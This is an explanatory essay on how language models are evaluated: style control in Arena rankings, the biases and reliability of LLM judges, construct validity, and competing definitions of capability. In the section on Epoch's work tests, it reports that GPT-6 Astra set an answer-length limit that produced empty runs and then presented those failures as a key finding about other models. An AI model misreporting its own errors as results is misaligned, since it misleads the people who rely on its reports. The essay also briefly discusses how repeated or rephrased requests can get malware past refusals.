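Here a and b are the models' strengths, z is the difference in length between the two replies, and γ is the effect of length on the vote. A program estimates the strengths and γ together from all the votes. Before a final rescaling, z is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it relative, so replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, while replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. Similar terms cover the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

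The estimated effect was 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for any kind of formatting. If one rescaled unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one unit longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. This effect is modest for a single vote, but it changed some models' rankings a lot.

| Model | Original rank | Correcting for length | Correcting for formatting | Correcting for both |
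|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three of these models were tied for sixth place at first but finished up to 14 places apart. The top two models on the leaderboard did not move. Correcting for formatting helped Claude 3 Opus more than correcting for length did, although length had the larger coefficient. Long replies tend to contain more formatting, so leaving length out of the formula shifts part of its effect to the formatting terms. The coefficient for lists, for example, rises from 0.031 to 0.111. The later post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the formula to emojis and emotional tone.

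Style control can still overcorrect because, as LMSYS notes, writing out the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. A randomized test, such as showing some randomly chosen voters a shortened version of the same reply, would avoid this problem.

Judge models can also favor length more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects the judge's choices for length, which raises the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's votes had no such correction, so the adjusted rankings are closer to those of ordinary voters, which may still reflect a preference for length.

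Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, turn this comparison into a test. They model the judge's underlying score for a reply as

judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

where the feature might be length or emotional tone. A small set of human labels is enough to estimate β and γ. If γ for length is clearly above zero, the judge rewards length more than people do, and the formula can correct its scores. They warn that removing a preference that judges and people share could make the two agree less. An evaluator who wants to predict what users will choose should therefore keep people's preference for length, while one who wants to compare the substance of replies should try to remove it.

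### Whether the verdict follows the rubric

KIEval's judge marks five aspects before giving an overall score, but it may not base that score on them. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem in four judge models, using Arena-Hard's 500 chat prompts. The judges compared replies on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted a formula to predict the verdict from the five marks.

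For GPT-4o mini, 26% of the variation in verdicts remained unexplained, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B, and 71% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the settings. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, so the judges hardly distinguished between them. Conciseness was the exception, but it had little influence on the verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes the same tendency to mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance.

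The unexplained part could be chance, which largely averages out over 500 prompts, or a preference that the rubric doesn't mention, which does not. Converting the verdicts into ratings hides which one it is. After the conversion, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the ratings, even though many individual verdicts had little to do with the rubric. Feuer and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the uncertainty in the raw verdicts as well as the ratings.

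KIEval's four inversions don't depend on how GPT-4 weighted the aspects. In each inverted pair, the model with the higher KIEval score also has a higher average score across the five benchmarks on every aspect, including judged accuracy. Any average of the aspects with positive weights would therefore produce the same inversions.

Changing the weights in a composite score can change how it ranks models. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) uses a program to score 18 models on four signs of repetitive writing, such as reusing the same opening words. Roongta and colleagues tried 500 random sets of weights, and none preserved the complete original order. Mistral Large had the worst score in 97% of the trials, but Kimi K2.6 had the best in only 58%. Reweighting takes seconds, so it is worth trying before arguing about which aspects matter most.

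### Whether the judge notices a real difference

A judge that gave every reply a 3 would be consistent, but it couldn't tell good replies from bad ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both invariance and sensitivity. Invariance is the share of cases in which the verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a change of tone. Sensitivity is the share in which the verdict changes after an edit that should matter.

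One study tested how well seven judges detect scientific claims that go further than their evidence. An edit might turn "this drug may help some patients" into "this drug may help all patients", which widens the claim, or into "this drug certainly helps some patients", which makes it more definite. Human annotators confirmed which edits made a claim worse. At comparable settings, the judges had an average invariance of 0.945 but a sensitivity of only 0.319. All seven were better at noticing wider claims than more definite ones.

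These figures apply to overstated scientific claims, so they don't show how often GPT-4 misses a fault in a conversation. They suggest, though, that a confident tone could keep a candidate from losing marks. The same method is easy to apply to conversations. An evaluator could change "dropped" to "rose" in Alder's explanation of the bottle and check that judged accuracy falls. Adding two sentences that repeat earlier points should lower judged conciseness without changing judged accuracy.

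Chen and colleagues also question the usual way of validating judges, which is to see how often they agree with existing human labels. They trained simple predictors that used only surface features of the text, such as length and formatting. These reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes collected for MT-Bench. A judge could therefore reach similar agreement without understanding the replies. The voters may still have considered content, since better replies may also be longer or tidier.

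Trying to remove a surface cue can create another. RewardBench, a dataset for testing judges, limits correct replies to at most the length of the incorrect ones. As a result, picking the shorter reply is right for 59.7% of pairs.

### Which aspects judges mark reliably

Some aspects of a reply are harder to mark consistently than others. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* gives seven judges the same task in four slightly different wordings, one of which contains typos. A statistical model then estimates the quality of each reply and the reliability of each judge's marks. The conventional minimum for acceptable reliability is 0.7.

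| Aspect | Material | Rating scale | Reliability across the seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | News summaries (SummEval) | 5 points | 0.83–0.93 |
| Coherence | News summaries (SummEval) | 5 points | 0.84–0.94 |
| Coherence | Dialogue (TopicalChat) | 3 points | 0.79–0.86 |
| Coherence | Assistant replies (HelpSteer-2) | 5 points | 0.40–0.68 |
| Correctness | Assistant replies (HelpSteer-2) | 5 points | 0.54–0.76 |
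| Verbosity | Assistant replies (HelpSteer-2) | 5 points | 0.74–0.87 |
| Understandability | Dialogue (TopicalChat) | Yes or no | 0.34–0.53 |

Coherence is one of the aspects that judges mark most reliably in summaries, but the one they mark least reliably in assistant replies, so an aspect's reliability on one kind of text is a poor guide to its reliability on another. One reason may be that modern assistants rarely write incoherently, so judges have few real differences to detect. The judges also marked verbosity in the assistant replies more reliably than correctness. If the same holds for KIEval, its conciseness marks may be more trustworthy than its marks for judged accuracy, although nobody has tested this.

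The rating scale also affects reliability. For dialogue, changing from three points to five raised the reliability of coherence ratings to between 0.90 and 0.95, but seven points brought no consistent further gain. More detailed instructions made the judges less sensitive to wording but hardly changed reliability. KIEval uses a four-point scale, and trying five points would cost nothing extra.

All these figures describe marks for single replies. A model's average over hundreds of replies can be much more reliable, as long as the judge's errors don't all favor the same models.

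### How much voters differ

People also disagree about which models are better, so human ratings may not settle a dispute between judges. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, the correlation between individual Arena users' Bradley-Terry rankings and the overall ranking was close to zero on average. It ranged from −0.55 to 0.75 across users and was below 0.1 for 57% of them.

These users had cast at least 25 votes each and asked 59 different questions on average. The data covered 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six of a typical user's comparisons. With so few votes, a model will sometimes win or lose all its comparisons, and it then has no finite best rating under the Bradley-Terry formula. Elo ratings don't have this problem, because each vote moves them by a limited amount. That may be why the same users' Elo rankings agreed better with the overall ranking.

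Some of the variation appears to be real. A model given only a user's topics and writing style predicted that user's ratings better than the average of all users did, with 35% lower error for Elo and 12% lower error for Bradley-Terry. But the test included only 18 users, and the researchers chose the model's design by its results on those same users, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Splitting each person's votes in half and ranking the language models separately from each half would be a more direct check. If the two rankings agreed no better with each other than with the overall ranking, most of the apparent difference in taste would be noise.

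An evaluator who relies on human ratings should therefore use several raters who resemble the intended users. Yu and colleagues' annotators rated 100 conversations, about 14 per candidate, which is enough to check the judge in general but not to confirm the order of two particular models.

### A procedure for one inverted pair

The following steps test whether an inversion between two models comes from the judge. They all use the same saved conversations, so only the judging changes.

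1. **Use a second judge.** Have a model from another developer mark the conversations with the same instructions. Keep the number of rounds fixed, because a stricter judge might otherwise end more conversations early. If the two judges disagree about the order, treat it as unknown until people have read the replies.

2. **Collect blind human ratings on a sample.** Hide the models' names, show the replies in random order, and ask separately which is more accurate and which is better overall. By the calculations in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, detecting a model that wins 70% of decided comparisons takes about 37 of them, for an 80% chance of success. A model that wins 60% takes 153, and one that wins 55% takes 617. If two models are that close, calling them tied is usually more sensible than paying for the ratings.

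3. **Control for length.** Add a length term to the formula, or compare only replies of similar length. If the order changes, have people read some of the longer replies to see whether the additional text is useful.

4. **Repeat the judging.** Run the judge several times, with small changes in wording and, for pairwise choices, with the two replies in swapped positions. If a judge picks the same reply 80% of the time, a majority vote over five independent runs will pick it 94% of the time. At 55%, five runs only raise this to 59%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* classes 28% of its questions as this unstable kind, which need 15 or more runs to give a dependable verdict. Repetition removes only random errors, so a judge that always favors long replies will favor them in every run.

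## Which measure should count as capability

Some inversions will remain after all of these checks. Suppose Cedar still picks more correct options than Alder on fresh questions, while human raters and judges from several companies still prefer Alder's conversations. Both results are real, and more testing of the same kind won't show which model is more capable, because that depends on what "capable" means. Researchers have defended at least four definitions.

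### Accuracy, because answers can be checked

The main argument for accuracy is that polish can raise human ratings but not a multiple-choice score, and polish is easy to train. The best-known evidence is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On benchmarks of knowledge and programming, however, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style but few of its facts, which the raters mostly failed to notice.

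Later work supports only part of this. Style can still improve with almost no gain in skill, as it did for the assistant in *RSI Arena* whose ratings from voters rose sharply while its benchmark scores barely improved. But a model can also gain real skill through imitation if the replies it copies contain worked reasoning, as the mathematics model that learned from DeepSeek-R1 did in Wang and Heckel's comparison.

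Developers can also raise multiple-choice accuracy easily, by training a model on leaked questions or on the question format. Ease of training is therefore a reason to prefer whichever test the developer hasn't trained for, which could be either one.

Critics of accuracy also reply that a model may need only to recognize the right option. Chandak and colleagues' results support this, but the objection applies only to the answer options. A supporter of accuracy can switch to answer matching, which removes the options but still grades responses against an answer key.

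The harder problem is that many abilities have no answer key. In the philosophy paper *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin call some capabilities "benchmark-resistant", such as writing beautiful poetry and organizing a particular user's calendar. Explaining to a worried user why a bottle collapsed is somewhere in between, because the physics has a correct answer but there is no single correct way to explain it.

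### Conversation, because that is how people use models

Yu and colleagues built KIEval because a model may have memorized the correct option, whereas follow-up questions show whether it can apply what it knows. *ChatBench*, by Chang and colleagues, gives a more practical reason to test models in conversation, since a chatbot's accuracy when answering alone was a poor guide to how well people did with its help.

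Both arguments rely on what psychologists call ecological validity, the similarity between a test and the situation we use it to learn about. Harding and Sharadin think it gets too little discussion in machine learning. In their example, if a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative will mostly handle reviews of romantic comedies, its test should contain many of them. The same test could be a bad one for a model with a different use.

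The usual objection to conversational scores is that they mix a model's ability with its manner and the judge's taste. This is fair for overall ratings and votes. It is weaker for KIEval's judged accuracy, which shows the same four inversions as the overall score, although a biased judge could still distort both. It doesn't apply to *ChatBench*, where the score is the share of questions that users answered correctly, so a chatbot's manner could raise its score only by helping users find the right answer.

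*ChatBench* has a different limitation because it measures a person and a model together. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. A model that can't write malware by itself might still enable an inexperienced programmer to write some. GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3.1 8B can therefore be large when the models work alone and small when people use them.

The way a model writes is sometimes part of its ability. Some *AcuityBench* replies put warnings late, where a reader in a hurry could miss them, so the order of the sentences affects whether the advice works. Wordiness is harmless in some replies and a failure in others, and a judge who can give only one conciseness score can't record the difference.

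### Both scores as imperfect signs of underlying abilities

A third view is that capability consists of abilities nobody can observe directly, and that both scores are only indirect evidence of them. Each score should then be judged by its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 conference articles on language-model benchmarks for construct validity. About 48% of the benchmarks measured something whose definition is contested, and only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues warn that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading without such evidence.

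In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. Tests of the same trait should correlate even if they use different methods, which is called convergent validity. Those correlations should also be higher than the ones between tests of different traits, even when the latter use the same method, which is called discriminant validity.

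The smallest version needs two traits and two methods. The traits could be knowledge of physics and the ability to keep track of a conversation, each measured once by a multiple-choice test and once by a judge. For conversation tracking, the multiple-choice test could show a transcript and ask which of four replies fits what the user said earlier. Each model then has four scores, which form six pairs, and the table gives invented correlations for these pairs under two possible outcomes.

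| What the two scores share | Pairs | Scores mostly reflect ability | Scores mostly reflect method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability | Knowledge by options and by judge; tracking by options and by judge | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| The method | Knowledge and tracking, both by options; both by judge | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Neither | Knowledge by options and tracking by judge; tracking by options and knowledge by judge | 0.24 | 0.08 |

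In the third column, a model that knows physics does well on any test of it, while in the last column, models that please the judge do so on every subject.

These values come from a simple formula. Let ability account for a share A of the variation in each score, method for a share M, and chance for the rest. Let g be the correlation between the two abilities, and suppose the methods' effects are independent of each other and of the abilities. The expected correlations in the three rows are then

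A,  gA + M,  gA

The third column uses A = 0.6 and M = 0.1, and the last uses A = 0.2 and M = 0.6, with g = 0.4 in both. Scores pass the discriminant test if A is greater than gA + M, so M, the method's share, must be less than (1 − g)A. With A at 0.6 and g at 0.4, that limit is 0.36. If g is 0.9 because larger models are better at nearly everything, the limit falls to 0.06, and a small method effect is enough to make an otherwise good pair of tests fail.

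KIEval supplies part of such a table. Its judged accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.71 with multiple-choice accuracy, which is the same property measured by a different method. The correlation with judged coherence, a different property measured by the same method, is 1.00. Under Campbell and Fiske's standard, the first correlation should be higher than the second. A halo effect would explain the result, but so would a real link between accuracy and coherence.

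Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same logic on a large scale, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, and dropped eight because the models' scores were too close together or depended on formatting. Among the remaining 48, rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Reasoning and knowledge may therefore not be distinguishable abilities, at least as these benchmarks measure them.

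They then estimated how much a shared concept and a shared format each contribute to agreement between two rankings, using benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal, three concepts that are each tested in more than one format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between tests with a judge model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero. Tests with a judge model agreed mainly with each other, whatever they were supposed to measure.

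Desai and colleagues included only single-turn tests, so their result doesn't cover dialogue. Two benchmarks may also agree weakly because they use the same word for different things. Still, the result is a reason to expect judged scores and accuracy to rank some models in opposite orders, even if both are meant to measure the same ability. It also makes a second judge-scored chat test weaker confirmation of the first than it seems. A test of the same ability that uses no judge would be a better check.

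A benchmark can measure the wrong thing. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct option is that the question is not answerable. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just be bad at noticing missing information. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy had, on average, a 0.15 higher correlation with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

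Anyone who argues that capability is neither score has to say what it is. Maimon and colleagues' eight statistical factors are one candidate. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) offers another, a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share the same kind of conditions. Under this definition, one failed item proves little, because the wording may have been ambiguous or the grading program may have misread the answer. Failing most items that require, say, keeping track of a revised price is stronger evidence that the model lacks a capability.

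### An exam designed for people

People have relied on exams for human professionals for decades, so these exams might avoid such problems. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the exams that Spain uses to select doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists for specialist training. The January 2026 exams had 839 valid multiple-choice questions. The study tested 12 configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, varying the prompt for every model and the reasoning effort for GPT-5.2.

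The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly. A human candidate with that score would have an excellent claim to a place. That claim rests on the assumption that someone who can answer these questions has probably also learned the rest of what a medical education teaches, which is usually true of people.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested whether the same exam questions are hard for people and models. For each question, they compared the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of the 12 configurations that did. The rank correlation was 0.40. It was low partly because of a ceiling effect, since all 12 configurations correctly answered 668 of the 828 questions in this comparison. The researchers therefore simulated models for which the same questions are hard as for people, but which are better by a constant amount and have the same ceiling. The simulation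 gave a correlation of 0.63, with a range of 0.59 to 0.66. The observed correlation is well below that, which suggests that questions are hard for people and models for partly different reasons.

Surface cues, such as the length of the options, can't account for scores above 90%. A program that used only cues of that kind got 34.4%, about the same as always picking the longest option. But the study's 12 configurations come from only two companies and ran once each, and the models could have seen similar questions even though the exams are recent.

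García-Hidalgo and colleagues organize their conclusions as a series of inferences, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The official answer key supports the first inference, from the recorded answers to a score. The inference from that score to performance on other questions and prompts has less support, and the study didn't test the inference to clinical competence. Checkable answers support only the first inference. A conversational score needs the later ones too, and its first is weaker because a judge replaces the key.

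### What a model can do when it tries

Harding and Sharadin approach capability through the philosophy of human abilities. A pianist doesn't lose the ability to play by sitting in a room without a piano, or by preferring to talk. On an old philosophical analysis, to be able to do something is to be such that you would do it if you tried. Their version for models is roughly this:

A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across queries whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X.

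Applying the definition requires choosing which queries test X and what counts as success. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, any solved examples, and how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. The word "reliably" excludes luck. Without it, a program that produces random tokens would count as capable of any task, because it would occasionally succeed by chance, even at writing a correct proof.

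The clause about explanation replaces "trying" so that the definition doesn't assume a model has intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioral test in which the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to X, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. Suppose a user tells a model to reply "57" whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The reply is correct, but it would still be 57 if the first number were 24, so it isn't evidence of addition. Memorized test answers also fail, because the model can't repeat its success on an unseen question.

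This test classifies Cedar's two bad replies differently. When the user asked whether a glass jar would cave in too, Cedar answered that jars are good for storing food. If Cedar gives much the same reply when asked instead whether the lid will be harder to open, the reply is better explained as chat about jars than as an attempt to answer. It is then a non-attempt, and little evidence of whether Cedar could explain what happens to the jar. The earlier claim that the bottle caved in because plastic is light looks more like a failed attempt, so it counts against Cedar, whereas both replies would lower an overall conversational score.

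A tester runs many queries on a model under several sets of conditions, discards the non-attempts by a rule fixed in advance, and computes the success rate on the rest. Suppose a model gets 100 requests, ignores or refuses 90, and succeeds on 7 of the other 10. It succeeds on 7% of all requests but 70% of those it attempts. With just ten attempts, the 95% interval around that 70% runs from about 35% to 93%. Harding and Sharadin therefore warn against strong claims about a model that attempts only a narrow range of queries.

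The weak point in Harding and Sharadin's definition is the phrase "some set of background conditions". Because success under one set is enough to establish an ability, no number of failures can rule it out, since the next prompt might work. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a capability is present if average performance over a range of queries and prompts is clearly above a baseline and holds up under small changes in wording. Suppose a model gets 95% on four-option questions with one prompt and 20% with each of nine others. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model has the ability, provided the answers pass their test. But its average is 27.5%, barely above guessing, so under the stricter definition the ability is at best latent, meaning that prompting or a change to the model's internal activations can bring it out, whereas an absent ability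 requires further training.

A developer could also excuse every embarrassing reply by classifying it as a non-attempt. Fixing the rule in advance helps, but someone still has to decide what X is. Cedar's remark about food storage is a non-attempt if X is explaining air pressure, but a clear failure if X is holding a conversation that follows the user's questions.

### A wordy model and a fluent one

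A model might get 85% of a benchmark's questions right but bury every answer in four paragraphs. It would be highly capable by accuracy but mediocre by conversational quality. Someone who treats both scores as evidence of capability would want to know whether the low score comes from a single judge's dislike of long replies.

The account based on trying suggests a simple experiment, which is to tell the model to answer in at most three sentences. If its replies become short and stay correct, the verbosity was a default and the model could already converse well. If accuracy drops sharply, the model may need the extra text to work out its answers. The Muse-trained assistant in *RSI Arena* is a possible example of this, since it reasoned at length and did far better in mathematics than with voters.

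Suppose a model gets 50% but converses very well, like Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models. Its conversational score may be high because the judge missed factual errors, which human fact-checking would reveal. Its low accuracy could also be misleading, as it was for the Step-trained assistant in *RSI Arena*, which failed GPQA Diamond mainly because of a formatting rule. The tester should therefore vary the prompt and the answer format here too.

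The two cases differ, though, because a search tool can supply facts that the model never learned, while an instruction to shorten replies can't. It's then unclear whether the tool counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin treat this as a matter of convention and suggest counting a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed in every evaluation. If a company sells its chatbot only with search switched on, it makes sense to credit the fluent model with what it can look up.

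### How the answer depends on the decision

A company choosing an assistant wants to know how the model will perform for its customers in its own product. It should test the model with its own instructions, because it controls them. If adding one line about brevity raises Cedar's conversational score from 2.9 to 3.4, Cedar matches Alder in conversation and keeps its seven-point lead in accuracy. If the company tries five sets of instructions and none helps, the possibility that a sixth would work is of no use to it. Accuracy also matters more for customers who can't spot a wrong answer than for experts.

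A researcher who reports that a new model reasons better than the last one is claiming an improvement in a general ability. Memorized answers cannot support that claim, though they might not bother a buyer whose customers ask only familiar questions. Harding and Sharadin accept that a model relying on memorized answers has the ability in that one environment but not in general. The researcher needs unseen questions, the same preparation for both models, and ideally an improvement that shows up under more than one method. A rise in votes would be weak evidence of better reasoning even if every vote were sincere.

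Limiting the harm people could do with a model calls for counting anything it can be made to do as a capability. If a model refuses 100 requests for malware, the tester still doesn't know whether it could write any, because it hasn't made an attempt. People who want to misuse the model will also rephrase their requests. A filter that blocks every dangerous reply removes the ability from the product but not from the underlying model, which matters if someone steals or publishes the model.

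Averages are the wrong statistic here as well, because one success may be enough. If a model produces working malware in 2% of independent attempts, a user who makes 100 attempts and can recognize a success has an 87% chance of getting at least one. Poor conversational quality does little to reduce this risk, since a determined user will put up with a rambling assistant. Testing the model alone can also underestimate what a user could do with it, because a person may supply the steps it lacks.

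### Nearly tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared a benchmark ranking with performance an employer would care about. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave both models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

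The gap shows how much models can differ in professional work even when they nearly tie on a benchmark score that combines many tests. It doesn't show that Fable is better to talk to, because the work wasn't conversation. It also isn't a rank inversion, since a near-tie on one measure doesn't contradict a lead on another.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research, and each output was scored on what share of the requirements for a human employee it met. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that supplied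 a finished experiment and asked for the analysis would not have exposed this mistake.

In the October round, the two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both scored 65% and had close index scores, 166 and 164. Near-equal index scores therefore accompanied equal work scores in October but a 17-point gap in November. The tasks may have changed between the rounds, so Astra's 65% in both doesn't show that its ability stayed the same.

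Models with nearly equal totals can also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics on the index, but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Someone choosing a model for programming would weigh these scores differently from someone choosing one for mathematics.

The size of the November gap depends on the decision too. None of the six models Hong tested met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. An employer who wants to hand over a task completely would count Fable and Astra as equal, because both failed every time. For an employer willing to correct the output, the 17 points could mean many fewer mistakes to fix.
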